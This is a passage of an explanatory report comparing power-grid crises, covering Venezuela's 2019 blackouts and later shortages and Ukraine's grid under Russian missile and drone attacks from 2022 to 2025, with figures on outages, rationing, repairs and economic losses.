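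Codhez recorded that in Maracaibo five litres of petrol cost $8 and a refill of a five-litre water bottle cost $1 or 3,500 bolívares. In some places ten minutes of phone charging also cost $1, so an hour cost more than the monthly minimum wage of 18,000 bolívares, or about $5 at the same exchange rate.

Families who received dollars from relatives abroad could still buy things, while many others could not. Dollars were already spreading because the bolívar was losing value fast, and the blackouts gave shopkeepers another reason to accept them. By the end of 2019, people were using dollars for about half of purchases in the largest cities and a larger share in Maracaibo. Maduro, whose government had long restricted foreign currency, publicly welcomed the change that November.

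### Oil, aluminium and the cost

Venezuela earned most of its export income from oil, and its oil industry ran on power from Guri. At the port of José, plants that process heavy crude for export shut down on 7 March. They restarted briefly in mid-March and stopped again on 25 March. Their backup generators were out of service. An executive at one of the plants told Argus that stopping and starting was the most dangerous part, so leaving the plant off was safer. One neighbouring plant kept producing some oil using its own limited power supply.

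Early internal estimates at the state oil company put average March output as low as 500,000 barrels a day, half of February's level. OPEC later estimated about 730,000, still nearly 300,000 below February. That is a loss of about 9 million barrels over the month, worth around $500 million, though US sanctions also held back production.

Aluminium smelters are even more sensitive to a power cut. If the current stops for more than a few hours, the molten metal solidifies in the smelting cells, and each cell needs expensive work before it can run again. The blackout froze the last working cells at the state smelter Venalum, which is close to the dams. Venalum had been running at a small fraction of its capacity for years, so the loss of output was modest.

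Viscidi and Graham cite early estimates that the March blackout cost the economy more than $875 million, or about $30 per person. Venezuela's annual output was then between $70 billion and $100 billion, or $1.2 billion to $1.6 billion over six days. By this estimate, the country lost more than half of its normal output during those days. This seems plausible for a blackout that closed most schools and businesses, but the figure is rough, and even basic economic data were unreliable at the time. It also leaves out the later blackouts and the months of rationing.

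### The looting of Maracaibo

For the first two days people in Maracaibo, a city of 1.6 million, mostly helped each other. Neighbours cooked their meat together before it rotted, and some shops gave away milk, vegetables and plantains, according to Caracas Chronicles' *The Sack of Maracaibo* (2019). Many of the small businesses that looters later attacked had donated food.

Bloomberg traced the unrest to Saturday afternoon, 9 March, when an ice company began demanding payment in dollars. In the heat, people needed ice to preserve food and medicine. A crowd ransacked the factory, then emptied nearby pharmacies and shoe shops. Other districts were still calm on Sunday morning, and people played dominoes outside. Looting was worst on Monday and Tuesday and continued in some places after the power returned.

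Looters damaged 105 of the 270 shops at one shopping centre, according to Euronews' *Shopping centre looted amid Venezuela blackout* (2019). Elsewhere they took cash machines, door frames, copper wire and even furniture from a church, as well as food. Empresas Polar, the country's largest private food company, lost 22 trucks and 160 pallets of food. Business leaders estimated that looters had hit about 500 businesses and that the damage could easily exceed $200 million.

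There was looting elsewhere in Venezuela, but the Associated Press found none on this scale, according to Fox Business' *Venezuelan city devastated by looting during power outages* (2019). A long blackout alone cannot explain the difference, because other western states were also without power for days.

Poverty made the blackout more dangerous in Maracaibo. In a 2018 survey there, 47 percent of people said they bought food every day, so they had little at home when the shops closed. But Caracas also had many poor families, and young people arrested for looting there said their children were hungry.

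Security forces responded much more forcefully in Caracas than in Maracaibo. In Caracas, police used tear gas and the National Guard arrested 70 people, according to Caracas Chronicles' *Caracas Stopped at the Edge of Mayhem… For Now* (2019). In Maracaibo, security forces arrived late or not at all, according to the same outlet's *Maracaibo Is Helpless Against Looters* (2019). Bloomberg's reporters saw one police car in a whole day of touring the looted areas. Codhez also had reports of police officers and soldiers taking part in the looting.

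The local authorities disputed this. The mayor said security forces had dispersed criminals, and the governor, Omar Prieto, announced 570 arrests and blamed businesses for poor security. Ricardo Costa, a local business leader, asked why a thousand guardsmen could turn out against protesters but only 50 against looters at a shopping centre. Costa's organisation opposed the government, but Codhez and the reporters in the city gave similar accounts.

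Weak policing is probably the main reason the looting spread so far, because people soon learned that nobody would stop them. But its effect is hard to separate from that of the blackout's length, since Caracas also got its power back sooner. TAB's forecast in Germany that mass looting would be unusual holds for most of Venezuela, but Maracaibo was a serious exception, with mass looting after only two or three days.

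### Why the west bore most of the rationing

On 31 March Maduro announced 30 days of electricity rationing, with power cut to different areas in turn. Many people could not watch the broadcast because they had no power. The next day a senior Corpoelec official said that only 6,000 of the country's 34,000 megawatts of generating capacity were working.

Venezuela had also rationed electricity in 2016, when it cut power for four hours a day over 40 days and put government employees on a four-day week. The 2019 cuts were far longer in the western state of Zulia, where people spent 18 to 20 hours a day without electricity until April, according to Amnesty International's *Punished Zulia* (2019). Two weeks of such cuts add up to at least 250 hours without power, twice as long as the first blackout lasted in the worst-hit parts of Maracaibo.

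Maracaibo, in Zulia, is about 1,000 kilometres from Guri, at the end of a chain of damaged lines and substations, and Zulia's own power plants were working at 14 percent of capacity. The government also chose to protect the power supply to Caracas, partly because unrest there was a greater threat to the government than unrest in Maracaibo. The cuts led to protests in Maracaibo. According to a witness in Amnesty International's *Venezuela* (2019), police and soldiers fired tear gas at peaceful demonstrators, most of them elderly.

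A few hours of power a day are easier to live with than a continuous blackout, because people can refill their reserves and hospitals can refuel and service their generators between cuts. But a few hours may not keep a city's water system working. Amnesty International reported that about 90 percent of Maracaibo had no running water after 27 March.

Chronic power shortages also bring voltage swings that ruin refrigerators and medical equipment, and businesses have to pay for generators year after year. Foreign crews and relief supplies are less likely to arrive because no single day looks like a disaster. All 79 deaths that the hospital survey linked to power failures before March 2019 came from routine outages like these.

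Corpoelec kept the grid going partly by moving equipment from one site to another. For example, it moved a 765-kilovolt transformer from San Gerónimo to Guri, according to Argus. This let it send more hydropower from the dam but left San Gerónimo with less equipment. Years later, the country still depended on the same dam and lines.

### Did a US cyberattack black out Caracas in 2026?

On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Maduro in a raid on Caracas, and parts of the city lost power. President Donald Trump said that "a certain expertise that we have" had turned off the lights, as quoted in SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack’s Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*. US officials later told The New York Times that the operation had cut the power with a cyberattack and that hackers had restored it minutes later. Some neighbourhoods near the military base where Maduro was staying had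 no power for up to three days, according to SC Media's *Cyber strikes during Maduro’s capture substantiated*.

Physical damage, as well as a cyberattack, may have caused the outage in Caracas. CyberScoop (2026) examined videos, photographs and accounts from the city that showed heavy damage at three or more substations. Experts told the publication that this damage could explain the outage without any hacking. It is also possible that hackers briefly switched off much of the city, while bombs or gunfire caused the longer outages near the base. But the only evidence for the cyberattack comes from US officials, who have not published technical details.

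If the officials are right, Maduro's claim that the United States could attack the grid through its computers was more plausible than many engineers thought. That does not make a cyberattack in 2019 much more likely, because fires were burning beside the lines the day the grid failed, and a capability in 2026 is poor evidence of an attack seven years earlier.

### The grid after Maduro

Delcy Rodríguez, Maduro's vice president, became acting president. In June 2026 the government signed preliminary agreements with two foreign companies. GE Vernova, a US manufacturer, would help add 1,000 megawatts within two years and more than 5,000 within four. IMPSA, an Argentine company under US ownership, would repair the Macagua dam and finish another, Tocoma, where work had stalled more than a decade earlier.

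On 24 June two earthquakes killed more than 6,000 people and damaged power plants near the coast. GE Vernova's chief executive said that, without the earthquakes, the company might have been very close to a contract by August, according to Caracas Chronicles' *Venezuelans Rage as Blackouts Intensify* (2026).

That month Venezuela had its most intense wave of blackouts since 2019, according to AS/COA's *Venezuela's Overwhelming Electricity Crisis*. Even Caracas was no longer spared long cuts. Residents elsewhere, interviewed for Xinhua's *Venezuelans struggle with blackouts as U.S. sanctions, natural disasters hit power supply* (2026), said they usually lost power for three to seven hours a day. Where Corpoelec had a timetable, it often didn't follow it, and text-message warnings sometimes came after the power had gone out. People bought rechargeable fans and battery units but still could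 not plan their day. The mayor of the eastern town of Lechería accepted that cuts might be unavoidable and demanded only a reliable schedule.

By September, some places had power cuts of up to 16 hours, and people were protesting in several states (Véliz, 2026, *Apagones de hasta 16 horas provocan protestas en varios estados de Venezuela*). Demand kept growing, partly because of new investment in oil. In late November it reached 16,597 megawatts, the highest in nine years (Gomez, 2026, *16.597 MW*).

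EFE's *La crisis eléctrica venezolana* (2026) cites experts who put the shortfall at 3,000 to 4,000 megawatts, or about a fifth of demand. If the shortfall lasted all day and Corpoelec spread the cuts equally, every customer would lose power for four to six hours a day, which is close to what many people reported. The much longer cuts in some towns suggest that Corpoelec did not spread them equally.

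Hydropower plants were running at 75 percent of their capacity and thermal plants at 15 percent. The government promised to add 7,400 megawatts, about twice the shortfall, and backed a new electricity law to attract private investors. The experts doubted it would add that much because it had published no plan or deadlines.

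## Ukraine, 2022–2023: attacks on substations

In the winter of 2022–2023, Ukraine repeatedly had to repair its grid, the main task in Puerto Rico, and restart it, the main task in Venezuela, while Russia kept firing missiles and drones at its power system. On 23 November 2022, about two thirds of customers lost power. Engineers reconnected the grid into a single system by the next morning. For most of that winter, Ukrainians lived with rationing rather than a continuous blackout.

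### A grid with room to spare

Soviet planners built Ukraine's grid for heavy industry, much of which later closed. The country used about 300 billion kilowatt-hours in 1991 and now uses less than 100 billion, according to Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, who ran the transmission operator, Ukrenergo, from 2020 to 2024. In Euromaidan Press' *Why does Ukraine’s grid survive missiles that would black out Europe?* (2025), he put the grid's spare capacity at 200 to 300 percent, compared with about 20 percent in the rest of Europe. These are round numbers, but spare capacity on that scale helps explain why a missile could destroy a large transformer without customers noticing.

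Ukraine also had plenty of power plants. At the start of 2022 they could supply 37,600 megawatts, not counting wind and solar, according to the UN Development Programme's damage assessment, *Towards a Green Transition of the Energy Sector in Ukraine* (2023). Nuclear plants generated half of the country's electricity and coal plants almost a quarter, according to the IEA's *Ukraine's Energy Security and the Coming Winter* (2024).

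Until February 2022, Ukraine's grid was connected to those of Russia and Belarus. Ukrenergo disconnected it hours before the invasion, for a planned test of running alone, and never reconnected it. Ukraine had planned to join the continental European grid in 2023, but European operators connected it as an emergency measure in March 2022, three weeks after the invasion. Kudrytskyi believes the grid would have collapsed without this link, because a large grid absorbs sudden losses that would destabilise a small one.

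At first the war left Ukraine with more electricity than it needed. Factories closed, millions of people left, and demand fell by about 30 percent. So even after Russian troops occupied the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe, Ukraine could export power until 11 October 2022, according to *On the verge of blackout* (2023), an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW.

### Why a damaged substation can strand a working plant

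Russia had struck local energy sites from the start. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Weaponizing Winter* (2024) describes how shelling stopped a power station at Shchastia, in the east, three days before the full invasion and left the town's water and sewage pumps without electricity. Nationwide attacks began on 10 October 2022, when Russia launched 84 missiles and nearly 40 hit their targets. Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrenergo jointly with regional power suppliers manage to restore power supply* (2022) reported that Ukrenergo and the regional power companies restored supply almost everywhere within about a day.

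Later strikes did more lasting damage. By the end of December, Russia had damaged or destroyed 41 of the 94 most important high-voltage substations in government-held territory, and had hit more than half of those more than once, according to Ukrainian figures in UNDP and the World Bank's *Ukraine Energy Damage Assessment* (2023). Yale Humanitarian Research Lab's *Bombardment of Ukraine’s Power Generation and Transmission Infrastructure*, which was based on remote research, identified 223 incidents of damage between October and April but could verify only 66 with high confidence. This evidence confirms a wide campaign but not the exact count of substations.

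Substations are good targets because so much power passes through so few of them. A Ukrainian nuclear plant sends most of its output over 750-kilovolt lines to a handful of substations. There, large transformers called autotransformers lower the voltage to 330 kilovolts for the regional networks. If a missile wrecks the autotransformers, the plant has to reduce its output or disconnect, even if its reactors are undamaged, because the other lines cannot carry all of its power. Reactors also draw electricity from the grid for cooling, so the same damage can endanger the plant.

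UNDP reported that the strikes had wrecked the 750-kilovolt network, which made it hard to send power from western to eastern Ukraine. Puerto Rico had a similar problem when its southern plants could not supply San Juan.

Russia also hit the power plants. By December their available capacity had fallen by about 60 percent, partly because some were in occupied territory or lacked fuel. In January OSW could not easily tell whether the shortage came mainly from damaged lines or damaged plants. UNDP, which had more data, attributed the power cuts mainly to damage to substations, lines and control rooms.

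### The blackout of 23 November

On 22 November Kudrytskyi called the damage to the grid "colossal", Kyiv Independent's *Ukrenergo* reported. The same day he told a briefing that a total blackout was possible, depending on which sites the next missiles hit (Media Center Ukraine's *Ukrainian power grid proves its resilience again and again* (2022)).

The next missiles arrived the following afternoon. A man in Vyshhorod, just north of Kyiv, told Human Rights Watch (2022) that one exploded beside his building at about 2:10 or 2:15 p.m. Ukraine's military counted 67 cruise missiles and said it had shot down 51. The rest, along with a few drones, hit at least 16 power plants and substations in Kyiv and eight regions, according to OSW's *Kremlin energy blackmail. 274th day of the war* (2022).

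The damage split the grid into several isolated sections, and the frequency fell. This triggered automatic protection at the Rivne, South Ukraine and Khmelnytskyi nuclear plants, according to the state nuclear company's statement in Mind.ua's *Rivne, South Ukraine and Khmelnytsky NPPs were disconnected from the power system* (2022). All nine of their reactors disconnected, which removed 7,835 megawatts of capacity and worsened the shortage that had tripped them. OSW wrote that Ukrenergo had been forced to suspend the reactors, but the nuclear company's account is more likely to be right because the company ran them.

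At about 3:30 p.m. the occupied Zaporizhzhia plant, which was no longer generating, lost its outside power too. It was the first time all of Ukraine's nuclear plants had lost outside power at once, according to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. Diesel generators kept the cooling systems running. At Zaporizhzhia, eight generators ran until shortly before 9 a.m. the next day, and the plant had enough diesel for at least ten days.

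Nearly 80 percent of people in Kyiv lost electricity and water right after the strikes, and the UN said the whole city was without water that day. Parts of Moldova, which shares Ukraine's grid, also lost power.

Unlike Venezuela, Ukraine had neighbours with spare power to help restart its grid. Kudrytskyi says operators re-energised the system from the European grid. They started hydropower and thermal plants before the reactors, according to Babel's *All power plants in Ukraine are gradually returning to work*. The energy minister said in Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine's power system again integrated since 4 am Thurs after blackout* (2022) that the separated parts of the grid had been reconnected by 4 a.m. That was less than 14 hours after the strikes, about as long as Spain and Portugal needed in 2025 with undamaged equipment.

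Critical users got power back first. The same morning, the minister said that critical infrastructure had power again across the country (Interfax's *Ukrainian power grid again working as single whole* (2022)). DTEK, the largest private energy company, reconnected hospitals and water utilities in all its regions before households, according to Mind.ua's *DTEK restored the operation of power plants and power grids*. But that evening, 15 regions were still short of both electricity and running water, so reconnecting water utilities evidently had not restored water everywhere.

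Restoring power to households took much longer than restarting the grid. On the evening of 24 November, the system was meeting less than half of the country's demand. The next morning, half of Kyiv's customers still had no electricity, though most of the city had water. By that afternoon, supply had reached about 70 percent of demand, according to Oleksandr Kharchenko, director of a Ukrainian energy research centre, in Media Center Ukraine's *Power Engineers Returned the System to Operation in 10–11 Hours After Blackout* (2022).

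The electricity shortage then hardly eased. On 30 November the country was still 27 percent short, as Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian energy company on Russia's attacks on infrastructure* reported. OSW found that it took a week to restore power to 80 percent of the customers who had lost it. The restart itself took half a day, but there was still not enough electricity for everyone.

### How Ukrenergo shared out the shortage

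The rationing had begun a month before the blackout. President Volodymyr Zelensky asked people to use less electricity from 20 October, and Ukrenergo announced that it would cut power for several hours a day across the country (Kyiv Independent's *Russia’s blackout blitz on Ukrainian energy sites escalates ahead of winter*). In Media Center Ukraine's *Ukrainian energy grid is fully under control* (2022), Kharchenko stressed that operators were cutting power deliberately, a practice known as load shedding, and had not lost control of the grid.

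Each day Ukrenergo gave the distribution companies a limit, based on the state of the grid the day before. DTEK used most of its share for hospitals, maternity homes, waterworks and heating, and divided the rest evenly among its other customers. When it had enough power, it published a schedule so that people could plan their day or week. Otherwise it made emergency cuts and tried to give everyone some power in the evening. On 29 November DTEK reintroduced emergency cuts in Kyiv and scrapped the schedule it had used since October.

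DTEK could not switch off a block of flats on the same line as a hospital, so some residents had power all winter while their neighbours had outages. In January, the government also exempted companies from emergency cuts until the end of April if they imported their own electricity.

Ukraine later settled on six groups of customers, which take turns without power. Kudrytskyi described one group off at a time as fairly mild and four as "nasty". If the groups rotate equally, customers lose power for four hours a day with one group off and 16 hours with four off. He also said that a national shortage of 20 percent means switching off two or three of the six groups. The share is higher than 20 percent because the groups exclude protected users, which leaves the other customers to bear the whole shortage. His figures are consistent if these households and other ordinary customers use 40 to 60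 percent of the electricity.

UNDP and the World Bank estimated that Ukrainian households spent an average of five weeks in total without electricity between 10 October and the end of December 2022, or about ten hours a day. The time without power varied widely, even within a city.

| Place | Period | Time without power | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyiv, many flats | From 23 November | Nearly two days without a break | Kyiv Independent |
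| Kyiv, some residential areas | Late November | 4 to 12 hours a day on the schedule, longer with emergency cuts | Kyiv Independent |
| Lviv, one family in the centre | 23 to 29 November | 8 to 10 hours a day | Human Rights Watch |
| Lviv, one building elsewhere | Mid to late November | 10 to 18 hours every other day | Human Rights Watch |
| Many cities | Early December | Up to 18 hours at a time | Human Rights Watch |
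| Kyiv region | 16 to 20 December | 80 percent still had no power four days after a strike | OSW |
| Whole country | March and April 2023 | No scheduled cuts | UNDP |

The Lviv figures come from two residents, so they are only examples. Lviv is in the far west, a long way from the front, but its power cuts were as long as Kyiv's.

When power returned, the surge in demand burnt out fuses in large blocks of flats. DTEK asked customers to turn on the lights first, then the kettle, and to wait 20 to 30 minutes before using the washing machine.

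To reduce demand, the government offered every citizen up to five LED bulbs in exchange for old ones. It hoped that 50 million new bulbs would save 1,500 megawatts at peak hours, and the European Commission promised to pay for 30 million of them. The IEA later estimated the saving from the EU-funded programme at up to 1,000 megawatts, about as much as a nuclear reactor produces, without new lines or transformers.

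### Water, hospitals and phones

Water was one of the first services to fail after each big strike. On 31 October about 80 percent of Kyiv's residents lost their supply. UNDP and the World Bank counted at least 4.6 million Ukrainians without access to safe water and named power cuts as a major reason. Kyiv got most of its water back within two days of the November blackout, whereas the average Puerto Rican household waited more than two months. Kyiv recovered faster because operators could give the pumps whatever electricity they had. District heating held up better that winter than many had feared. Strikes and shelling had damaged only 2.4 percent of the country's boiler houses, but the rest still needed electricity.

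Hospitals also had priority, but the World Health Organization's European director said that hundreds of hospitals and clinics were no longer fully operational because they lacked fuel, water or electricity.

Patients at home had no such protection. Human Rights Watch interviewed a woman in Kyiv whose 75-year-old mother had advanced lung cancer and depended on an oxygen concentrator. Without power, her mother's blood oxygen fell to 70 percent within minutes, low enough to damage organs. The family raised money for a car battery that ran the machine for two hours. A charity then lent them a portable device that lasted up to six hours, but many of the power cuts were far longer.

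Mobile networks worked poorly during power cuts. OSW reported that 93 percent of Ukraine's 32,000 mobile antennas relied on batteries, which lasted up to four hours and took about a day to recharge. With ten hours of cuts a day, most batteries would run out and never fully recharge. People also switched to mobile data when their home wi-fi went off, which overloaded the antennas that still worked. On 29 December, 79 percent of users in Sumy and 75 percent in Odesa had internet problems for several hours.

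Since March 2022 the three main mobile operators had let customers use one another's networks free of charge, so a phone could connect to any of their masts that still worked. The operators also bought generators and shared electricity with councils and businesses that had generators of their own. Offices and companies increasingly used Starlink terminals, which connect to the internet by satellite and need little power.

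Ukrainian Railways kept trains running with diesel locomotives where the overhead lines had no power, though often with long delays. The Kyiv metro stopped after some of the strikes, and people sheltered in its stations. Many schools taught partly online because of air raids, so a power cut could end the lesson for pupils at home.

### Generators, cash and Points of Invincibility

Shops, banks and filling stations had time to prepare because the power cuts had been getting worse for weeks. Among the biggest fuel chains, OKKO and WOG had backup power at 90 percent of their stations by the end of December, and SOCAR had it at all of its stations.

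On 26 December the National Bank launched a network of nearly 1,500 bank branches that would stay open in a blackout. Each had a generator, a second communications channel and extra cash. Customers of any bank could withdraw money there without a fee, a fallback Venezuelans did not have in 2019.

Private generators made up for much of the lost supply. Ukraine imported fewer than 200,000 between January and October 2022, then up to 470,000 in November and December, after the government suspended import duties and value-added tax on them. The government also let people store up to 2,000 litres of fuel without a permit. Kyiv, Lviv and other cities paid between half and three quarters of the price of a generator for blocks of flats. But small businesses often could not find or afford one, and electricity from generators cost several times as much as grid power.

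For people without a generator, the government opened Points of Invincibility, public rooms or tents with heating, water, electricity, internet and a phone signal. By 22 November there were more than 4,000, in council offices, schools, post offices and emergency service buildings, and by the end of the year there were 11,500. Each could hold up to 500 people, though many were much smaller. Even with 500 places each, they would have had room for only 5.75 million people at a time, fewer than one in five Ukrainians. People could charge a phone or warm up for an hour there, but the points could not have housed a city that had lost its heating.

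### Repairs between attacks

Ukrenergo had some spare transformers, but not enough, and many early repairs were temporary. UNDP and the World Bank estimated that the grid needed about 60 more autotransformers and about 340 smaller units. On 24 November, the energy minister said the key question was how quickly Ukraine could get equipment, and that engineers had found ways to use parts of the grid that ran at other voltages (Interfax, 2022).

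Yet by the end of March 2023, crews had fully restored 29 of the 42 substations damaged by then, and the other 13 were working with restrictions. The work went this quickly partly because not every hit destroyed a main transformer. In several cases, crews only had to replace nearby switchgear and measuring equipment. The grid also had so much spare capacity that a substation could supply its region with fewer transformers than before the war.

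Ukraine also had many workers who knew the equipment. Ukrenergo employed 8,000 people, 6,000 of them in the field, while a typical European operator has 300 to 500 staff and hires contractors for the rest, according to Kudrytskyi. DTEK had another 14,000 working on its local networks. Puerto Rico had fewer than 2,000 lineworkers six weeks after Maria. The work in Ukraine was dangerous, and strikes in October and November killed three DTEK employees and injured 22.

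Foreign governments and lenders sent equipment and money. A $200 million World Bank package paid for items including autotransformers, circuit breakers and mobile boilers, according to Global Construction Review's *World Bank donates $200m to help fix Ukraine’s energy infrastructure*. Much of this aid was for the following winters because equipment took about six months to arrive. UNDP expected hardly any new equipment to be in place before the winter of 2023–2024.

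Operators also learned to limit the damage by shutting down some generating units when they expected a missile attack. A unit that is already off can't disconnect suddenly and lower the grid's frequency, and its equipment is less likely to be damaged when a line fails.

Ukrenergo also began to shield its transformers, first with sandbags and stone-filled wire cages and later with concrete shelters. Kudrytskyi says it spent $200 million to $300 million on shelters. In his view, they cannot stop a direct missile strike but can protect a transformer from dozens of drones, which carry smaller warheads. At one power plant in the east, he says, 16 drones destroyed the unprotected transformers, and the plant could no longer send out electricity even though its machine hall was intact. Kudrytskyi is defending his own programme, and most of the concrete came too late for the first winter. But because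 replacements take so long, a shelter is worth having even if it saves only a few transformers.

### Why the cuts ended by spring

The shortage had mostly ended by mid-February, and there were no scheduled cuts anywhere in March and April. UNDP attributed this mainly to substation repairs, but other factors contributed. Air defences improved, and Russia attacked substations much less often than in the autumn. Babel's *Prosecutor General’s Office* reported that all nine reactors in government-held territory were running by 11 February. Early floods then raised hydropower output, and the IEA noted that the winter was relatively mild.

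Low demand also helped. Ukraine used about a third less electricity from January to April 2023 than in the same months of 2021. But low demand does not explain the improvement since the autumn, because the grid was delivering more electricity. Consumption in the first quarter of 2023 was nearly 13 percent higher than in the last quarter of 2022.

Imports made little difference that winter. The government had hoped for up to 2,000 megawatts from the EU, but in January it arranged only 600 to 700, which it shared with Moldova, and actual imports were small. European power was expensive, and damaged lines could not carry it far beyond the border regions. The European connection was more useful for keeping the grid stable and restarting it.

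The repaired grid had very little spare capacity left. UNDP warned that it could run short of power again after the floods, especially if several reactors were out of service.

### Casualties and lost output

Strikes on energy sites killed at least 116 civilians and injured at least 379 between October 2022 and January 2023, according to the UN's *Report on the Human Rights Situation in Ukraine* (2023). The count includes only people hit by the missiles and drones, not those who died because an oxygen machine stopped or a flat was too cold, so it cannot be compared with the excess deaths in Puerto Rico.

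The power cuts did much less damage to the economy than the invasion had already done. OSW cites estimates from Ukraine's economy ministry that output was 35 percent below the previous year's level in August and September 2022, 39 percent below in October and 41 percent below in November. Compared with output just before the campaign, that is a further fall of about 6 percent by October and 9 percent by November. The calculation is rough, because fighting and export problems also changed from month to month.

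In one survey, the share of companies that called power cuts a problem rose from 5 percent in September to 78 percent in November, more than named any other difficulty. When the European Business Association polled companies in December, 40 percent had reduced production and 9 percent had suspended their activities. But 86 percent had bought generators, and many had changed their working hours to fit the power supply.

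Heavy industry could not adapt so easily. In November the ArcelorMittal steelworks in Kryvyi Rih was using less than a fifth of its capacity. Zaporizhstal made 79 percent less steel in December than a year earlier, though both companies also had trouble exporting their steel. Livestock farms needed generators for ventilation and heating.

A fall of less than 10 percent is still surprisingly small given that the average household had no electricity about 40 percent of the time. Venezuela probably lost more than half its normal output during the six days of its first blackout in 2019. Ukrainian businesses had some grid power on most days, along with generators and phones that worked at least part of the time. Ukraine's government cut its growth forecast for 2023 from 4.6 to 3.2 percent because of the strikes, but the economy grew by about 5 percent that year.

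## Ukraine, 2024 to mid-2025: the loss of power plants

Ukraine got through the winter of 2023–2024 with few power cuts but little capacity to spare. Early on 22 March 2024, Russia launched 88 missiles and 63 drones, many at the power system. About 1.5 million people lost electricity at once, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Attacks on Ukraine's Energy Infrastructure* (2024). In Kharkiv the air raid sirens lost power, so emergency workers travelled around the city to warn people of incoming attacks.

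Eight more waves followed by the end of August. Russia had mainly hit substations in the first winter of attacks, but now it also concentrated on thermal and hydroelectric plants. The UN mission recorded 25 strikes on thermal plants, seven on hydroelectric plants and at least 101 on lines and substations. The plants suffered far more damage than before. DTEK had three times as many damaged thermal units as in the winter of 2022–2023, and by June, 73 percent of Ukraine's thermal units were out of action.

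### Why plants take longer to replace than substations

When a missile wrecks a substation, engineers can often reroute power along other lines or through another transformer. Rerouting can't replace the output of a lost power plant, so supply falls unless other plants can generate more.

Replacing a plant is also slower. By 2025 Ukrenergo had built a large stock of spare equipment. Its acting head, Oleksii Brekht, told a discussion organised by DiXi Group, a Ukrainian energy think tank, that crews were installing large transformers in 16 to 20 days instead of the usual several months. That time covers only the installation of transformers already in stock. A thermal unit also needs a boiler, a turbine, a generator and controls, and manufacturers make many of these parts to order. Energy executives warned in July 2024 that some parts would take 12 months or more to make and install.

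Russia also struck plants again after they had been repaired. The UN mission described a large thermal plant that was badly damaged in the winter of 2022–2023 and took a year to restart at partial output. Missiles shut it down in 2024, workers restarted part of it, and a few weeks later more missiles shut it down completely. Russia destroyed the Trypilska plant near Kyiv in spring 2024 and hit it with 19 drones in September 2025, soon after it was rebuilt.

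### How much capacity was left

The International Energy Agency tracks Ukraine's dispatchable capacity, meaning plants whose output operators can raise or lower on demand. The figures include nuclear reactors, although these mostly run at a steady output. The table's data come from *Current Developments in the Ukrainian Energy System* (Sicheneder and Mikhnych, 2025), which reproduces the agency's series and adds its own estimate for February 2025. One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts.

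| Date | Available capacity (gigawatts) | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022, before the invasion | 38 | |
| After the winter of 2022–2023 | 19 | Occupation, destruction and damage |
| Early 2024 | 22 | Repairs during 2023 |
| End of spring 2024 | 13 | Attacks from March |
| Before the winter of 2024–2025 | 16 | Repairs during 2024 |
| February 2025 | 13 | Winter attacks |

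The IEA's *Ukraine's energy security*, published later in 2025, gives 12 gigawatts for the low point in spring 2024. Either way, Ukraine had about a third of its pre-invasion capacity.

Russian occupation probably caused most of the first drop in capacity. Ukrainian crews cannot repair or restart plants in occupied territory. The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant alone accounts for 6 gigawatts of the loss. The UN mission puts the total in occupied territory at about 18 gigawatts, but it measures this against a pre-war figure that includes wind and solar, so subtracting it from the IEA's 19-gigawatt loss would not show how much Russia destroyed.

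By contrast, nearly all of the 9 gigawatts of capacity lost between March and May 2024 was in government-held territory, and some of it was repairable. Many of the thermal units must have been damaged rather than beyond repair, because thermal plants supplied 25 to 30 percent of Ukraine's electricity the following winter, according to DiXi Group. Officials and journalists still often called all of the lost capacity "destroyed". Sicheneder and Mikhnych, for example, write that Russia had destroyed 90 percent of thermal capacity in 2024. Estimates of the capacity that crews restored during 2024 range from 3 to 5 gigawatts, partly because they cover different months. At least half of the capacity that Russia knocked out that year was therefore still out of service at the end of it.

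### The summer of 2024

Ukraine normally uses less electricity in summer than in winter, but in 2024 it ran short in June and July. Demand peaked at 12 gigawatts, and the IEA estimated that supply fell short by 0.8 to 2.3 gigawatts, even with imports.

Ukraine's 12 or 13 gigawatts of generating capacity should have been enough, but hot weather raised demand while some reactors were out for scheduled maintenance. Operators do this work in summer so that the reactors are ready for winter. At the worst point, the total supply was about 9.7 gigawatts. Up to 2 gigawatts of that was imported, so Ukraine's own plants were producing roughly 8.

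A gap of 2.3 gigawatts is 19 percent of peak demand. By Kudrytskyi's rule of thumb, a gap of that size requires switching off two or three of the six customer groups at a time, so each household loses power for 8 to 12 hours a day. With a gap of 0.8 gigawatts, only one group has to be off at a time, which cuts each household's power for about four hours a day. Hospitals and other protected users were exempt from the cuts, as were businesses that generated or imported at least 80 percent of their electricity.

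The reported cuts were similar or worse. Some areas, including Kyiv, had no power for 12 hours or more a day, and the worst-affected regions had electricity for only a few hours a day. A shortage at the evening peak need not last all night, but damaged local lines and emergency cuts made some outages longer than the national shortage alone required.

DiXi Group's *Electricity outages lasted 2 thousand hours for Ukrainian households in 2024* gives the most detailed record. Ukrenergo began cutting power to industry on 18 April and to households on 16 May. Household cuts were in force for 582 hours in July, or 78 percent of the month, including 18 full days. They were in force for 1,951 hours over the whole year.

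That total counts the hours when scheduled cuts were under way in most regions, but most customers still had power in any one of those hours. From June onward, an average of two groups out of six were off at once. A typical household would therefore have been without power for about 650 hours over the year, or 27 full days, plus any emergency and local outages. In less than three months of 2022, the average household had been without power for longer, about five weeks.

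### The attack of 26 August

The shortage eased in August as reactors returned from maintenance. On the morning of 26 August, Russia launched more than 200 missiles and drones, mainly at energy sites. About 8 million households, probably more than half of those in government-held territory, lost power without warning. Kyiv had its first unscheduled blackout since November 2022.

Scheduled cuts then ran around the clock for 11 days, from 27 August to 6 September. The grid did not break up into separate sections across the country, as it had in November 2022. But attacks on substations and grid fluctuations forced some reactors to disconnect or shut down that summer. On 29 August, the head of the IAEA said he was increasingly concerned about the safety of all the operating nuclear plants.

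### What the UN monitors found

The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine visited seven damaged plants and substations and 28 affected communities to assess how the campaign had affected civilians. It held 57 meetings with officials and energy companies, interviewed 65 residents, teachers, medical workers and specialists, and reviewed technical assessments by other agencies. The mission withheld site names for security reasons, which makes individual cases hard to check. It also left out the constant damage from shelling near the front.

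The strikes killed at least 18 civilians and injured 84. Most of the mission's report is about people who were nowhere near an explosion.

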